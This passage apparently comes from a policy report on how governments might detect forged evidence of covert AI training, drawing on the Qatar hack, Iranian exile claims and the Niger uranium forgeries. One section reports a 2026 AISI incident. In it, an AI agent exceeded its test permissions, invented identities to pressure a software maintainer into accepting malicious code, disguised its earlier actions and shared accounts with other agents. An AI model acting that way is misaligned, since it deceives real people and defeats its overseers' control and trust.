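A rival state outside the agreement might profit from a quarrel between two stronger powers, but that depends largely on what it wants from AI. Suppose it is two years behind the signatories and is training its own models. It catches up while the agreement lasts, and the leaders pull away again if the agreement collapses, so it has good reason to keep the agreement alive. A state that has given up on catching up, and wants the two powers too busy with each other to interfere in its region, is a better suspect.

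An ally might frame its protector's rival because it fears what the protector would concede to settle their AI dispute. After a settlement, the protector may be less willing to defend the ally against that rival. Kempkey and colleagues discuss the broader problem of alliance entrapment, in which smaller states draw their protectors into conflicts. They count India and Pakistan among the current risks because opposing great powers now back the two countries for the first time.

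The ally also has the easiest way to deliver a forgery. Intelligence services share reports with friendly services but often conceal the original source, so analysts who receive a file may trust it without knowing where it originated. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, reports based on forged papers about uranium from Niger reached Washington through an allied service. But an ally that depends on its protector would be risking its own defence.

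Suspicion that an ally forged evidence can be hard to settle. The accused state cannot rebut a document it has never seen, and a guilty state would also call the evidence a forgery. Arms Control Law's *Progress in Iran Nuclear Talks Depends on the Israeli Government Coming Clean* (2014), an opinion article, accuses Israel of spreading nuclear disinformation about Iran. At the time, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, wanted Iran to answer allegations that came largely from other countries' intelligence agencies. Iran had not been allowed to see much of the evidence, and it called what it had seen fabricated. The charge against Israel remains unproven.

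A faction in either state could forge the evidence. In the accusing state, opponents of the agreement inside the intelligence service could plant a false file where leaders would trust it, and might then help to investigate it. In the accused state, officials who want to resume training could leak forged evidence against their own government, hoping that the other state would withdraw first and take the blame. An outsider would struggle to match an insider's knowledge of names, formats and procedures, so mistakes in these suggest an outside forger, unless a faction made them on purpose.

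A company's motive depends on what it sells. An AI developer barred from training its largest models could gain a great deal if the agreement ended. A chip manufacturer might gain in the long run, but the accusation would probably lead first to sanctions, which could cut it off from all its customers in the accused state. A company can also forge evidence for a client. In 2023 European journalists reported that the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had hired a Swiss private intelligence firm, Alp Services, to discredit people and organisations that the government connected with Qatar or the Muslim Brotherhood. Such a firm has little motive except its fee, so officials may find it only by looking for its client.

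### The Qatar News Agency story

The UAE is also the main suspect in a case where false quotations helped bring about an embargo. *UAE hacked Qatari government sites, sparking regional upheaval*, a Washington Post article that The Independent republished in July 2017, describes the events. Early on 24 May 2017, a report on the website of the Qatar News Agency, the state news service, quoted Qatar's emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad al-Thani, calling Iran an "Islamic power" and praising Hamas. Within 45 minutes, the Qatari government sent out alerts that the information was false, but Saudi government outlets kept broadcasting it.

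Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt immediately banned Qatari media. In the first week of June, the Saudi-led countries cut relations, ordered Qatari citizens to leave, and closed their land, sea and air borders with Qatar.

American investigators at first suspected Russian hackers. WTKR's *US suspects Russian hackers planted fake news behind Qatar crisis* (2017), which carried a story CNN had broken, reported that the FBI had sent a team to Doha to help the Qataris. Russia had a plausible motive. In the version published by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, American officials thought it wanted to cause rifts between the United States and its allies. The link to the Russian government was weaker. KTLA's version reported that it was unclear whether the hackers were criminals or worked for the security services. One official inferred state approval from the general observation that "not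 much happens in that country without the blessing of the government".

Qatar itself then rejected the theory. Reid's *Qatar Accuses Gulf Neighbours Of Hacking Attack Blamed On Russia* reports that the Qatari foreign minister told CBS News the FBI had finished its inquiry and "it is not a Russian hacker". Qatar's attorney general said the hackers had used iPhones from the countries embargoing Qatar.

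The Post's article in July blamed the UAE. US intelligence officials said newly analysed information confirmed that senior members of the UAE government had discussed the plan on 23 May, the day before the hack. The officials, who spoke anonymously, did not know whether the UAE had done the hacking itself or paid someone else. The CIA, the FBI and the office of the director of national intelligence declined to comment. The UAE's ambassador in Washington called the story false, and DW's *UAE denies Qatar media hack* (2017) quotes a denial by the UAE minister Anwar Gargash.

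Evidence of a meeting on 23 May is much better than evidence of a motive, because someone who discusses a hack before it happens must know about it. But the public has only the officials' description of the evidence. Qatar's Government Communications Office's *Qatar regrets the involvement of the UAE in the hacking of QNA* (2017) treats the Post's article as unequivocal proof. *Compromise of Qatari website, leading to diplomatic rift* (2017), an entry in the cyber operations database of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, lists the UAE as the sponsor of the hack and relies on the same article. The three sources therefore don't confirm one another, because they all depend on the same anonymous officials.

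The officials may have had their own preferences. President Trump supported the embargo, while his secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, wanted it eased. A story that blamed the UAE helped Tillerson's side of the argument, and it also helped Qatar. The story may still be true, but officials should ask who gains from an accusation of forgery as well as who gains from the forgery.

The case only partly fits the idea of a forged accusation. The UAE was one of the states imposing the embargo, so if it planted the quotations, it probably wanted a pretext, like Kahn's large power that fakes a small country's missile launch. The quarrel was also much older than the hack. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain had accused Qatar in 2013 of sheltering their dissidents and funding terrorism, and a 2014 agreement did not resolve the dispute. When they and Egypt later made 13 demands, one was that Qatar close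 Al Jazeera, the television network it funds.

The Qatar case would fit better if the UAE had acted alone and deceived the Saudis, since an ally would then have misled its partner. American officials had suspected Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Egypt or some combination, and did not know whether the others had joined the UAE. But the embargo continued after Qatar's denial and the Post's article, and the UAE restored relations only in January 2021, so the false quotations probably weren't what kept the embargo in place.

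### Iranian exiles and secret nuclear sites

The National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exiled opposition group, has an obvious motive to accuse the Iranian government of breaking its nuclear commitments. It has done so several times. Outside analysts checked two of these accusations in detail, and their findings supported one and contradicted the other.

At a press conference in Washington on 14 August 2002, the exile group said that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak behind front companies. According to Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012), the revelations led to one of the most intensive inspections in the IAEA's history. Albright and Hinderstein (2002), in *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*, used the group's information to locate the two sites and buy satellite images of them. They concluded that the site near Arak appeared to be a plant for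 heavy water, which some reactors need. The exiles were right that Iran was building secret sites, but they had described Natanz as a place for making reactor fuel, and its buildings looked more like a plant for enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, which can also produce material for bombs.

The exiles may not have discovered either site. In *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006), the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis cites the journalist Mark Hibbs's reporting that American analysts had suspected Natanz and Arak for about a year, and that the IAEA received the exact coordinates around mid-2002. Lewis thinks that someone leaked the information to the exiles at about that time, and that they got the details wrong when they repeated it.

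John Negroponte, a former US director of national intelligence, credited opponents of the regime inside Iran with the revelation, but Lewis (2007) points out in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* that Negroponte did not hold that post in 2002. The leak is Lewis's inference, though Hibbs's dates do suggest that the American government knew first.

If Lewis is right, an investigator who looked only at the exiles' motives would have missed whoever gave them the information. The same possibility arose in July 2013, when the exiles announced another secret underground site shortly after Hassan Rouhani's election as Iran's president had raised hopes of diplomacy. The Carnegie Endowment (2013), an American research organisation, noted that they had identified no specific nuclear purpose for the site. It thought they might be getting information from people connected to foreign intelligence agencies,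 and wrote that a new underground nuclear site would be "poison" to talks between the United States and Iran.

The group made another accusation on 24 February 2015, while Iran was negotiating with the world powers over its nuclear programme. AFP's *Iran opposition unveils secret Tehran nuclear site* (2015) reports the group's claim that Iran was testing advanced centrifuges at Lavizan-3, a hidden site in the suburbs of Tehran. The evidence included Google Maps satellite pictures and information from "highly placed sources". Fox News adds that the group described four underground halls at the end of a 650-foot tunnel and produced a photograph of a lead-lined door a foot thick. The group demanded that the United States continue the talks only if the IAEA could inspect the site immediately, so the accusation was openly meant to affect the negotiations.

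Baxter (2015), in *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story*, compared the exiles' claim with public satellite images. Centrifuges use a great deal of electricity, but the site had no substation or high-voltage line. Warm air from underground halls should have melted patches of snow, but none appeared. He found no tunnel entrances for lorries, and more than a dozen images over ten years showed no motor vehicle on the grounds. The ground above the supposed halls looked untouched since 2004, although the exiles said that the site had operated since 2008. A shielding door would also have been unnecessary, since a few sheets of paper can stop the alpha particles that uranium emits.

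Lewis, who published Baxter's analysis, wrote that he and a colleague had found someone who had recently visited the site. The visitor's account matched Iran's explanation that the building produced identity documents. It is unclear whether the exiles invented the story or believed a bad source.

The group had the same motive in 2002 and in 2015, so officials could not have used its motive to decide which claim to believe. They could have used satellite images, because both claims named a place. Officials who trusted the group because it was right about Natanz would have been wrong about Lavizan-3, and officials who dismissed it after 2015 might miss a genuine site.

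In 2025 the exiles announced another secret facility, which they called the Rainbow Site, and Iranian officials dismissed the claim as a politically motivated fabrication, according to Straight Arrow News' *Satellite images allegedly show secret Iranian nuclear weapons site*. The exiles did have a political motive, but a government could point to that motive whether it was guilty or innocent.

### AI agents that invent identities

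An AI system acting without orders is the newest possible forger and the hardest to judge by motive. The most relevant evidence so far is the *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026, AISI was measuring how well AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. Its security staff noticed data leaving one of the test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

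AISI had run the challenges 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. The attempt failed because the maintainer refused the code.

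Some of this resembles what a forger would do. A forged accusation is more convincing if several apparently separate sources support it, and the agent tried to create that impression by inventing people. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A second source that seems to confirm a file could therefore be another agent using the same material.

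However, the incident was very different from an attempt to provoke states. The agent wanted to solve a hacking exercise, and it tried to deceive one software maintainer. To set two governments against each other, an agent would need a reason to want or cause the quarrel. It would also need to know what each government's analysts expected to see, and to deceive professionals who could check its story with satellites and spies.

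In these tests, AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that there was no permitted solution, but agents also misbehaved when they had the right instructions. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which leaves open how far the model recognised that the people were real. *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*, by Liu and Gold, reports a statement in which Anthropic stressed the "deliberately permissive conditions". AISI found no resulting harm in the real world.

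A more likely danger may be an agent that forges evidence because somebody asked it to find some. Suppose an intelligence service tells an agent to prove that a rival is training a prohibited model, and no such model exists. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules, and the agent could break them by inventing a document. This is conjecture, and nobody has reported such a case. If it happened, no government, group or company would have wanted the forgery, so officials would not find its origin by asking who gains. They would have to find out which AI systems had handled the file and what instructions those systems had.

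A state or company whose forgery was discovered might also claim, as an excuse, that its agent had acted alone. Officials should accept that only if the agent's logs support it, but the logs will usually belong to the party making the claim.

### Why motive alone proves little

Several actors usually gain from the same forgery. After the Qatar hack, the boycotting states gained a public justification for their embargo, and President Trump implied that the embargo was a result of his visit to Saudi Arabia. Neither fact shows who wrote the false quotations. If forged evidence of a covert training run became public, politicians who opposed the agreement would quote it, whoever had made it. An actor can exploit a forgery it did not expect, and the forger can miscalculate and end up worse off.

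Signs that someone knew about the accusation before it appeared distinguish between the people who gain from it much better than the gain itself does, though they can have innocent explanations. The alleged discussion of 23 May is one such sign. In an AI case, it might be an investor who had bet against a chip manufacturer's shares the day before, or a government that had already drafted its response to a file it had supposedly never seen.

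A list of actors with a motive can establish little about who is responsible. Suppose, for illustration, that officials think there is a 40 per cent chance that the evidence is genuine, a 20 per cent chance of an honest error, and a 40 per cent chance of forgery. If they identify five actors that would gain and consider them equally likely to be the forger, each has an 8 per cent chance of being responsible.

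If the officials establish that three of the five suspects could not have made or delivered the file, forgery as a whole becomes less likely, and the remaining possibilities all grow in proportion. Each of the other two suspects rises to only about 10.5 per cent, not the 20 per cent they would get if the officials split the original 40 per cent between them. The chance that the evidence is genuine rises to about 53 per cent, and the chance of honest error to about 26 per cent. The officials should also reserve some probability for a forger who is not on their list.

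## The first hours after an accusation arrives

Officials who receive a file about a covert training run can rarely find out within hours whether it is genuine, but they can preserve the evidence so others can test it later, and avoid steps they could not reverse if the file turned out to be false. In 2026 the US military reportedly came close to boarding a Chinese ship because of a report that nobody had checked properly.

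### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military about a Chinese ship in the Middle East that was supposedly carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the story for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and other outlets retold it.

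Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command, which runs the US military's commando forces, asked a chatbot to assess information about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the report was in the usual format and that commanders believed it was accurate.

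Four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the intelligence more closely, discovered the chatbot's part in it and called off the operation. The ship continued its voyage. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

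The case suggests that a false report can bring armed forces to the point of acting against a rival even when no one intends to deceive them. One anonymous source went further and said that the report "almost started a war", but that is an opinion about how China would have responded, and China might have protested instead of fighting. As far as anyone knows, no third party provoked the operation, so the case does not prove that an outsider could cause one on purpose. But the same weak checks would have helped a forger whose material reached the same analyst.

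Those checks may not have improved much. Officials told CNN that there is no single standard for checking AI-generated information, according to *US military AI blunder* in Hindustan Times. *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* in The Indian Express reports that analysts are under pressure to work faster, and that one source knew of similar errors elsewhere in the intelligence community.

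### Recording where the evidence has been

Officials should first record who delivered the file, when and in what form, and then every person and program that has handled it since. In the ship case, a note in this record that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have prompted the closer look much earlier. Each translation or summary can also drop a word such as "possibly", and a reader of the final version cannot tell. Officials should keep an untouched original and work on copies.

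The record should include who else has the file. If a newspaper or an ally also has it, the accusation may become public within hours, and officials will have less time to check it quietly. Investigators will also need the record if they try to trace a forger.

The next check is whether several reports share one origin. In circular reporting, a claim from one source comes back through other channels and looks like confirmation. Suppose an exile group gives the same file to an allied intelligence service and to a journalist. The ally passes on a summary without naming its source, the journalist publishes an article, and the accusing state's analysts write an assessment that cites both. That state's leaders now have three reports about the same data centre, all based on one file.

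AI tools can multiply reports in this way without any human deciding to. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* (2026) describes a hypothetical military exercise that includes a fictional missile strike. One AI assistant summarises the strike, another turns the summary into a briefing, and another finds the briefing and proposes an urgent response. The label marking the strike as part of an exercise disappears along the way, and an officer sees three consistent documents about a strike that never happened.

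The press coverage of the Chinese ship has the same weakness. The outlets that retold the story added little or nothing to what CNN's anonymous sources said, and they disagree on details. AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* attributes the quotations "entirely false" and "almost started a war" to one source, while The Indian Express attributes them to two. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* changed the second quotation to "almost started World War III" and credited it to CNN. A reader who counted each article as separate confirmation would be too confident in the story, and might also believe a more dramatic version of it.

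Officials can test whether a second report is independent by asking whether it would exist if nobody had written the original file. A satellite photograph that an analyst flagged as suspicious a month before the file arrived passes this test. A photograph that an analyst found suspicious only after reading the file is weaker support, because the analyst knew what to look for. Unless an ally names its source, officials should assume that its report may come from the same place as their own. A forger may also have created the second source, as the AI agent in AISI's tests invented several people to support its request.

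### Which steps officials could take back

While these checks continue, a government may want to act in case the accusation is true. A false alarm in 1979 shows how it can do so safely. On 9 November, someone mistakenly transmitted a recorded missile-attack scenario beyond the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command, which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada. American air-defence aircraft took off. Eurasia Review, drawing on a US diplomatic account from the time, reports that built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes. Commanders recalled the aircraft, none of which carried nuclear weapons, and no strategic nuclear unit had raised its alert level.

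Launching the aircraft would have helped a little if the attack had been real, and it had almost no downside when the attack turned out to be imaginary. After an accusation about AI training, the comparable steps would be to order more satellite images, tighten security at the accusing state's own data centres, draft sanctions without announcing them, or delay a decision on chip exports. A strike on a data centre, or sabotage that destroys equipment, cannot be undone.

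Some steps are harder to undo than they look. A government can withdraw a public accusation, though its leaders would have to admit that someone fooled them, and many would rather defend the charge. It can lift sanctions, but by then the accused state may have retaliated or found other suppliers.

The accused state may also misread a step that the accusing state considers harmless. In 1983 NATO held a command exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet forces responded with unusual readiness measures. A later US intelligence review concluded that some Soviet leaders may have feared the exercise was cover for a real attack, but it did not settle how strong that fear was. Officials should therefore prefer precautions that the rival cannot see or would not mistake for preparations to attack.

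### When to act and when to wait

A simple rule can help in deciding whether to act now or wait. Let *q* be the probability that the accusation is true, *W* the loss from acting against an innocent state, and *D* the loss from delay against a guilty one. The expected loss is (1 − *q*)*W* from acting now and *qD* from waiting, so acting now is better only if *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*).

Suppose *W* is 40 and *D* is 10, in invented units. The threshold is 40/50, or 0.8. If officials think the accusation has a 30 per cent chance of being true, the expected loss is 28 from acting and 3 from waiting, so they should wait. Now suppose leaders fear the rival is about to gain a decisive lead, which raises *D* to 160. The threshold falls to 40/200, or 0.2. At 30 per cent, the expected loss from acting is still 28, but from waiting it rises to 48. The rule now favours acting, although the evidence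 has not improved.

A forger can therefore succeed either by making the file more convincing or by making delay look more dangerous. The second may well be easier, because analysts can compare an alleged site with satellite images but cannot easily check a claim that the run will finish on Friday when the evidence is inside the building. Officials should treat a deadline in an unverified file as part of the accusation, and estimate *D* from what they know independently, such as how many chips the accused state could have obtained and how long a run on them would take.

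They can also overestimate *D* without a forger's help, by confusing the harm from a short delay with the harm from never acting. Suppose that never acting against a guilty state would do 160 units of harm, but a three-day delay would do only 10. Officials spend the three days on checks that always confirm a true accusation and expose a false one 80 per cent of the time. With *q* still at 30 per cent, the expected harm from waiting is 0.3 × 10, or 3, plus 0.7 × 0.2 × 40, or 5.6, for the cases where they wrongly act at the end. The total is 8.6, far below the 28 for acting at once. But if the deadline is real and the run will finish within three days, the delay itself does 160 units of harm, the total rises to 53.6, and acting at once is better.

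The threshold also differs from one measure to another, because some mistakes do more damage. The values of *W* below are again invented.

| Measure | Loss if the state is innocent (*W*) | Threshold if *D* = 10 | Threshold if *D* = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay chip exports for a week | 1 | 9% | 0.6% |
| Accuse the state publicly | 15 | 60% | 9% |
| Leave the agreement | 40 | 80% | 20% |
| Strike a data centre | 990 | 99% | 86% |

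The table makes mild measures look better than they are because it uses the same preventable loss for every measure. A week's delay in exports barely slows a training run if the chips have already arrived. If the delay would prevent a loss of only 1, its threshold is 50 per cent.

The formula also treats *W* as fixed, although the damage from acting against an innocent state depends on how that state responds. Acting on a forgery encourages other forgers too, and officials would have to add that harm to *W* themselves. Leaders may use the wrong *D*, because they can lose office for ignoring a real threat but can often blame the intelligence service if they overreact to a false one.

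The formula also doesn't help much when *q* is uncertain. Estimating *q* well requires careful testing of the evidence, and in the first hours officials may only be able to say that it is between 10 and 40 per cent. If the threshold for a step is 20 per cent, that estimate is too wide to settle whether to take it. A sensible government would then take only the steps with thresholds below 10 per cent and keep checking the evidence.

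### Whether to ask the accused state

Officials could also ask the accused state about the alleged run, but the question would reveal that somebody has accused it, and perhaps which site the accusation concerns. If the file came from a genuine informant, the question might expose that person to arrest. Once warned, a guilty state could not move a large data centre in a few days, but it could stop the run, delete records and start permitted work on the same chips.

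An innocent state would learn from the question that someone may be forging evidence against it, and it could look for the forger among people who know the site. It could also offer records or a visit before its rival had committed itself to anything.

Before officials question the accused state, they should collect any evidence that it could destroy. A bare denial would prove little, so they should ask for something that an innocent state could provide more easily than a guilty one, such as detailed electricity and maintenance records or an informal visit the next day. (Formal inspections need rules that the two states have agreed beforehand.) Officials can protect the source by asking about several sites, or about activity that satellites can see, without quoting the file. A refusal would be only weak evidence of guilt.

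A government that plans to strike has the strongest reason not to question the accused state first, because it would lose surprise by asking. But a mistaken strike does more damage than any other mistake in the table. Unless officials have independent evidence that the training run is about to finish, the risk of losing surprise seems a poor reason not to ask.

### Pakistan's reply to an invented threat

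In 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, treated an invented Israeli nuclear threat as real and answered it on Twitter without first asking Israel about it. The story, published on AWD News, attributed the threat to Moshe Yaalon, who had left the post of Israeli defence minister months earlier, so anyone who checked his name would have had reason to doubt it. Pakistan does not recognise Israel and has no embassy there, so Asif had no ordinary way to ask in private. Israel also denied the threat publicly.

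According to Modern War Institute, the supposed threat applied only if Pakistan interfered in Syria, so Pakistan would have lost almost nothing by waiting a day to check. Because *D* was close to zero, the threshold for any risky reply was close to 100 per cent, and an article on an obscure website fell far short of that.

The episode shows how readily a minister can answer a fake story with a real threat. Nobody has proved that the website wanted a conflict, since a site may invent such a story just to attract readers. Israel's response probably mattered as much as Asif's mistake. If Israeli officials had answered his threat with their own, each country would have had a real threat to point to, even if the original story was debunked.

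### Hotlines

Governments set up hotlines so that leaders can ask each other questions privately and quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on theirs in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when important messages had taken hours to arrive. It carried text instead of speech, which gave each side time to translate and think. In the first hours after an accusation, a similar line would let the accusing state question its rival before either had taken a public position.

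A hotline works only if the other side answers and the caller is genuine. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. During the Mumbai attacks of November 2008, Pakistan's president received a threatening call from a man who said he was India's foreign minister, and Pakistan put forces on alert. India denied that its minister had made the call. In an AI dispute, a forger could impersonate one government to the other, so officials should call back on a line they already know before they act on a message.

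### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, and it may become the natural place to raise an accusation about training (*US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides would use it to alert each other to serious incidents. According to The Straits Times, he wanted the wider dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

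The channel is meant for accidents, so that a state can warn its rival about a danger, often one that its own model has caused. A state that asks about a covert training run is instead accusing its rival of cheating, and the rival may refuse to discuss that on the same line. Public descriptions of the channel neither provide for such a question nor rule it out.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has publicly explained basic matters such as who will run the channel or how the two sides would handle an alert. Without that information, an official could not know whether a message sent at night would reach anyone with authority to reply.

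At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more communication on the safety risks of AI, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports pledges of greater cooperation but no major breakthrough. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. As of early December, it is unclear whether the channel is operating, and a government would be unwise to rely on it after receiving a suspicious file.

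## Testing evidence that may have been forged

Analysts normally test a document by asking whether it is internally consistent and fits what the government already knows. That works badly when its supplier may have forged it, because a forger tries to make it fit. Analysts then need to compare it with something the forger could not control, such as another country's archives or the inside of a building. American intelligence agencies relied on a claim about uranium from Niger for more than a year without making such a comparison. When inspectors made one, they exposed the forged papers behind the claim in four weeks.

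### The Niger uranium documents

On 15 October 2001 the CIA circulated a report from an unnamed foreign intelligence service that Niger planned to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. The UN had forbidden Iraq to buy uranium. A second report in February 2002 gave what the service said was the exact text of the agreement, now for 500 tons a year, and a third followed in March. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, cites newspaper articles in which anonymous US intelligence sources said the reports came from SISMI, then Italy's military intelligence service.

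The detail in the second report impressed analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, but the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the sale implausible, because a French-led consortium controlled Niger's mines and had little reason to supply Iraq. The mines produced about 3,000 tons a year, so somebody would have had to divert a sixth of their output without the consortium noticing.

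The US embassy in Niger found that the officials' names in the report closely matched the people in those posts, and took this as a reason to look harder at the claim. But anyone can look up the names of officials, so a forger would probably get most of them right. The embassy also noticed that the report put Niger's annual production at 4,000 tons, 1,000 more than the mining companies claimed.

The CIA then sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to ask his contacts in Niger. He concluded that the story was unfounded, but his trip changed no analyst's mind. CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency analysts expected Niger to deny a sale whether or not it had made one, so they learned very little from the denials. They were more interested to learn that a former prime minister had met an Iraqi delegation in 1999 and believed it wanted uranium, although he had steered the conversation away from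 trade.

By the autumn of 2002 the claim was part of the public case against Iraq. A British government paper of 24 September mentioned uranium from Africa, and a week later a US intelligence estimate said Iraq was "vigorously trying" to obtain it. The State Department bureau called the claims "highly dubious", but its dissent appeared about 60 pages away from the passage it disputed.

American analysts had still not seen the documents themselves. They could have seen them from 9 October, when an Italian journalist, Elisabetta Burba of the magazine *Panorama*, gave copies to the US embassy in Rome. According to IRmep, an advocacy group that misdates her visit to 2001, a man named Rocco Martino wanted 15,000 euros for publication of 17 pages, and her editor urged her to have the embassy authenticate them first.

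Within a week the papers reached the State Department, where an analyst noticed an odd stamp. The bundle also contained an unrelated paper about a military campaign against the world's major powers, supposedly joined by Iraq and Iran and organised by Niger's embassy in Rome. The analyst found this completely implausible, and because the paper had the same stamp as the uranium documents, he suspected all of them.

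His office offered copies to the other agencies on 16 October. Somebody at the CIA filed its copy in a vault, and the agency's Iraq analysts did not ask for one because they thought they already had the exact text. In January 2003 the State Department analyst emailed his colleagues that the agreement was probably a hoax. A CIA analyst then realised that his team did not have the papers, and copies arrived three days later.

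On 28 January, President George W. Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Saddam Hussein had recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa. American translators finished their version of the documents ten days after the speech, and some signs of forgery were missing from it.

The IAEA asked for the evidence on 6 January. The United States handed over the documents on 4 February and warned that it could not confirm the reports. On 3 March the IAEA told American diplomats in Vienna that the documents were forgeries, and four days later it told the UN Security Council. The invasion of Iraq began on 20 March.

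### The errors in the papers

The IAEA's statement to the Security Council, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, describes a method for testing documents that may be forged. Inspectors compared the form, format, contents and signatures of the suspect papers with those of genuine correspondence from several bodies of Niger's government. They also asked Iraq and Niger for their accounts. They concluded that the papers were not authentic, and outside experts agreed.

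Some of the errors could be found without a laboratory. Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, from a website critical of the war, mentions a signature of Niger's president that was clearly not his, and a letter dated October 2000 with the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. That letter had a September postmark, apparently from before it was written. Another letter, dated July 1999, referred to agreements from the following year. The agreement itself cited Niger's 1965 constitution, although the country had adopted a new one in 1999.

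One mistake was visible even in the reports that the CIA had circulated, which described 7 July 2000 as a Wednesday when it was a Friday. That alone would not have proved forgery, since clerks make mistakes too. The strength of such evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. Suppose that one genuine document in 50 gives a wrong weekday and one forged document in five does. With these invented figures, the mistake is ten times more probable if the document is a forgery. A letter that arrived before the date written on it would have a far higher ratio, because that almost never happens with genuine letters.

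The answers Wilson brought back from Niger are an example of a likelihood ratio close to one. If an innocent government and a guilty one would both deny the sale, a denial should hardly change anyone's opinion.

### Why the intelligence services had not caught them

*Yellowcake to 'Plamegate'*, an article in The Christian Science Monitor, quotes a presidential commission that called the papers "transparently forged" and the lack of any real review a major failure. But the errors were obvious only to someone who had the papers and a reason to check them.

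For a year, American analysts had only another service's reports, which contained no stamps, letterheads or signatures. Five of the seven officials named in them had held the stated posts, and the two mistakes concerned junior people. The first report named the correct foreign minister for October 2000, but the letter from that month had the signature of his long-departed predecessor. If the report drew on the letter, somebody corrected the name. An official might do that innocently while tidying a summary, but the correction would have removed the clearest sign of forgery.

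The CIA also never learned how the foreign service had obtained its information. A State Department analyst asked the CIA whether the source could take a lie detector test. When a CIA analyst asked about the source, the agency's operations branch replied that the source was very credible, which the analyst had no way to test.

Analysts gave the papers low priority when they arrived, because the CIA's case that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme rested mainly on Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes. In October 2002 the agency persuaded the White House to remove the uranium claim from a speech because the evidence was weak. But three months later nobody at the CIA asked for the same change to the president's address to Congress, and the agency's director did not read the draft.

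In a memo of 11 March 2003, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger*, CIA analysts accepted the IAEA's finding and added that the United States had expressed concern about the papers when it handed them over. The CIA did not conclude until June, in an internal memo, that without the papers there was too little evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad.

Proving that evidence was forged does not prove that the accused state is innocent, because a forger can invent evidence against a state that is really cheating. The IAEA concluded in its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) that the specific allegations against Iraq were unfounded, but that this did not show Iraq had never tried to import uranium.

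### What nobody established about the forger

No public inquiry has established who ordered the Niger documents. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Fake document tied to Niger Embassy*, published in March 2003, quotes an unnamed person close to the UN investigation who suspected that someone in Niger's embassy in Rome wanted quick money. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Italians Debate Role in Operative's Saga*, Martino said he got the papers through a contact at that embassy, with help from an Italian military intelligence officer, and sold them to a French intelligence agency. The Italian government flatly denied that its intelligence service had fabricated them.

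The Italian newspaper *La Repubblica* blamed a retired SISMI colonel, an embassy secretary who had long worked for SISMI, and Martino. *The American Prospect* accepts that account and dismisses a report by the Italian parliament's intelligence committee as part of a cover-up. *The Sunday Telegraph* quoted Italian sources who blamed French officials, and Gregory Copley, the editor of a defence newsletter, insisted that Libyan intelligence was responsible.

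These accounts cannot all be true, and most come from anonymous sources or from people with an interest in the answer. The motive matters because someone who forges only for money may not want a war. But the buyer of a forged file faces the same danger whether the motive was money or politics, and analysts could find the errors in the Niger papers without knowing the motive.

### Checks that a forger cannot prepare for

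A forger with access to current reference works, or to AI tools that can check details, would probably avoid the errors in the Niger papers. Correct dates throughout a file are therefore only weak evidence that it is genuine, but an impossible date is still strong evidence of forgery.

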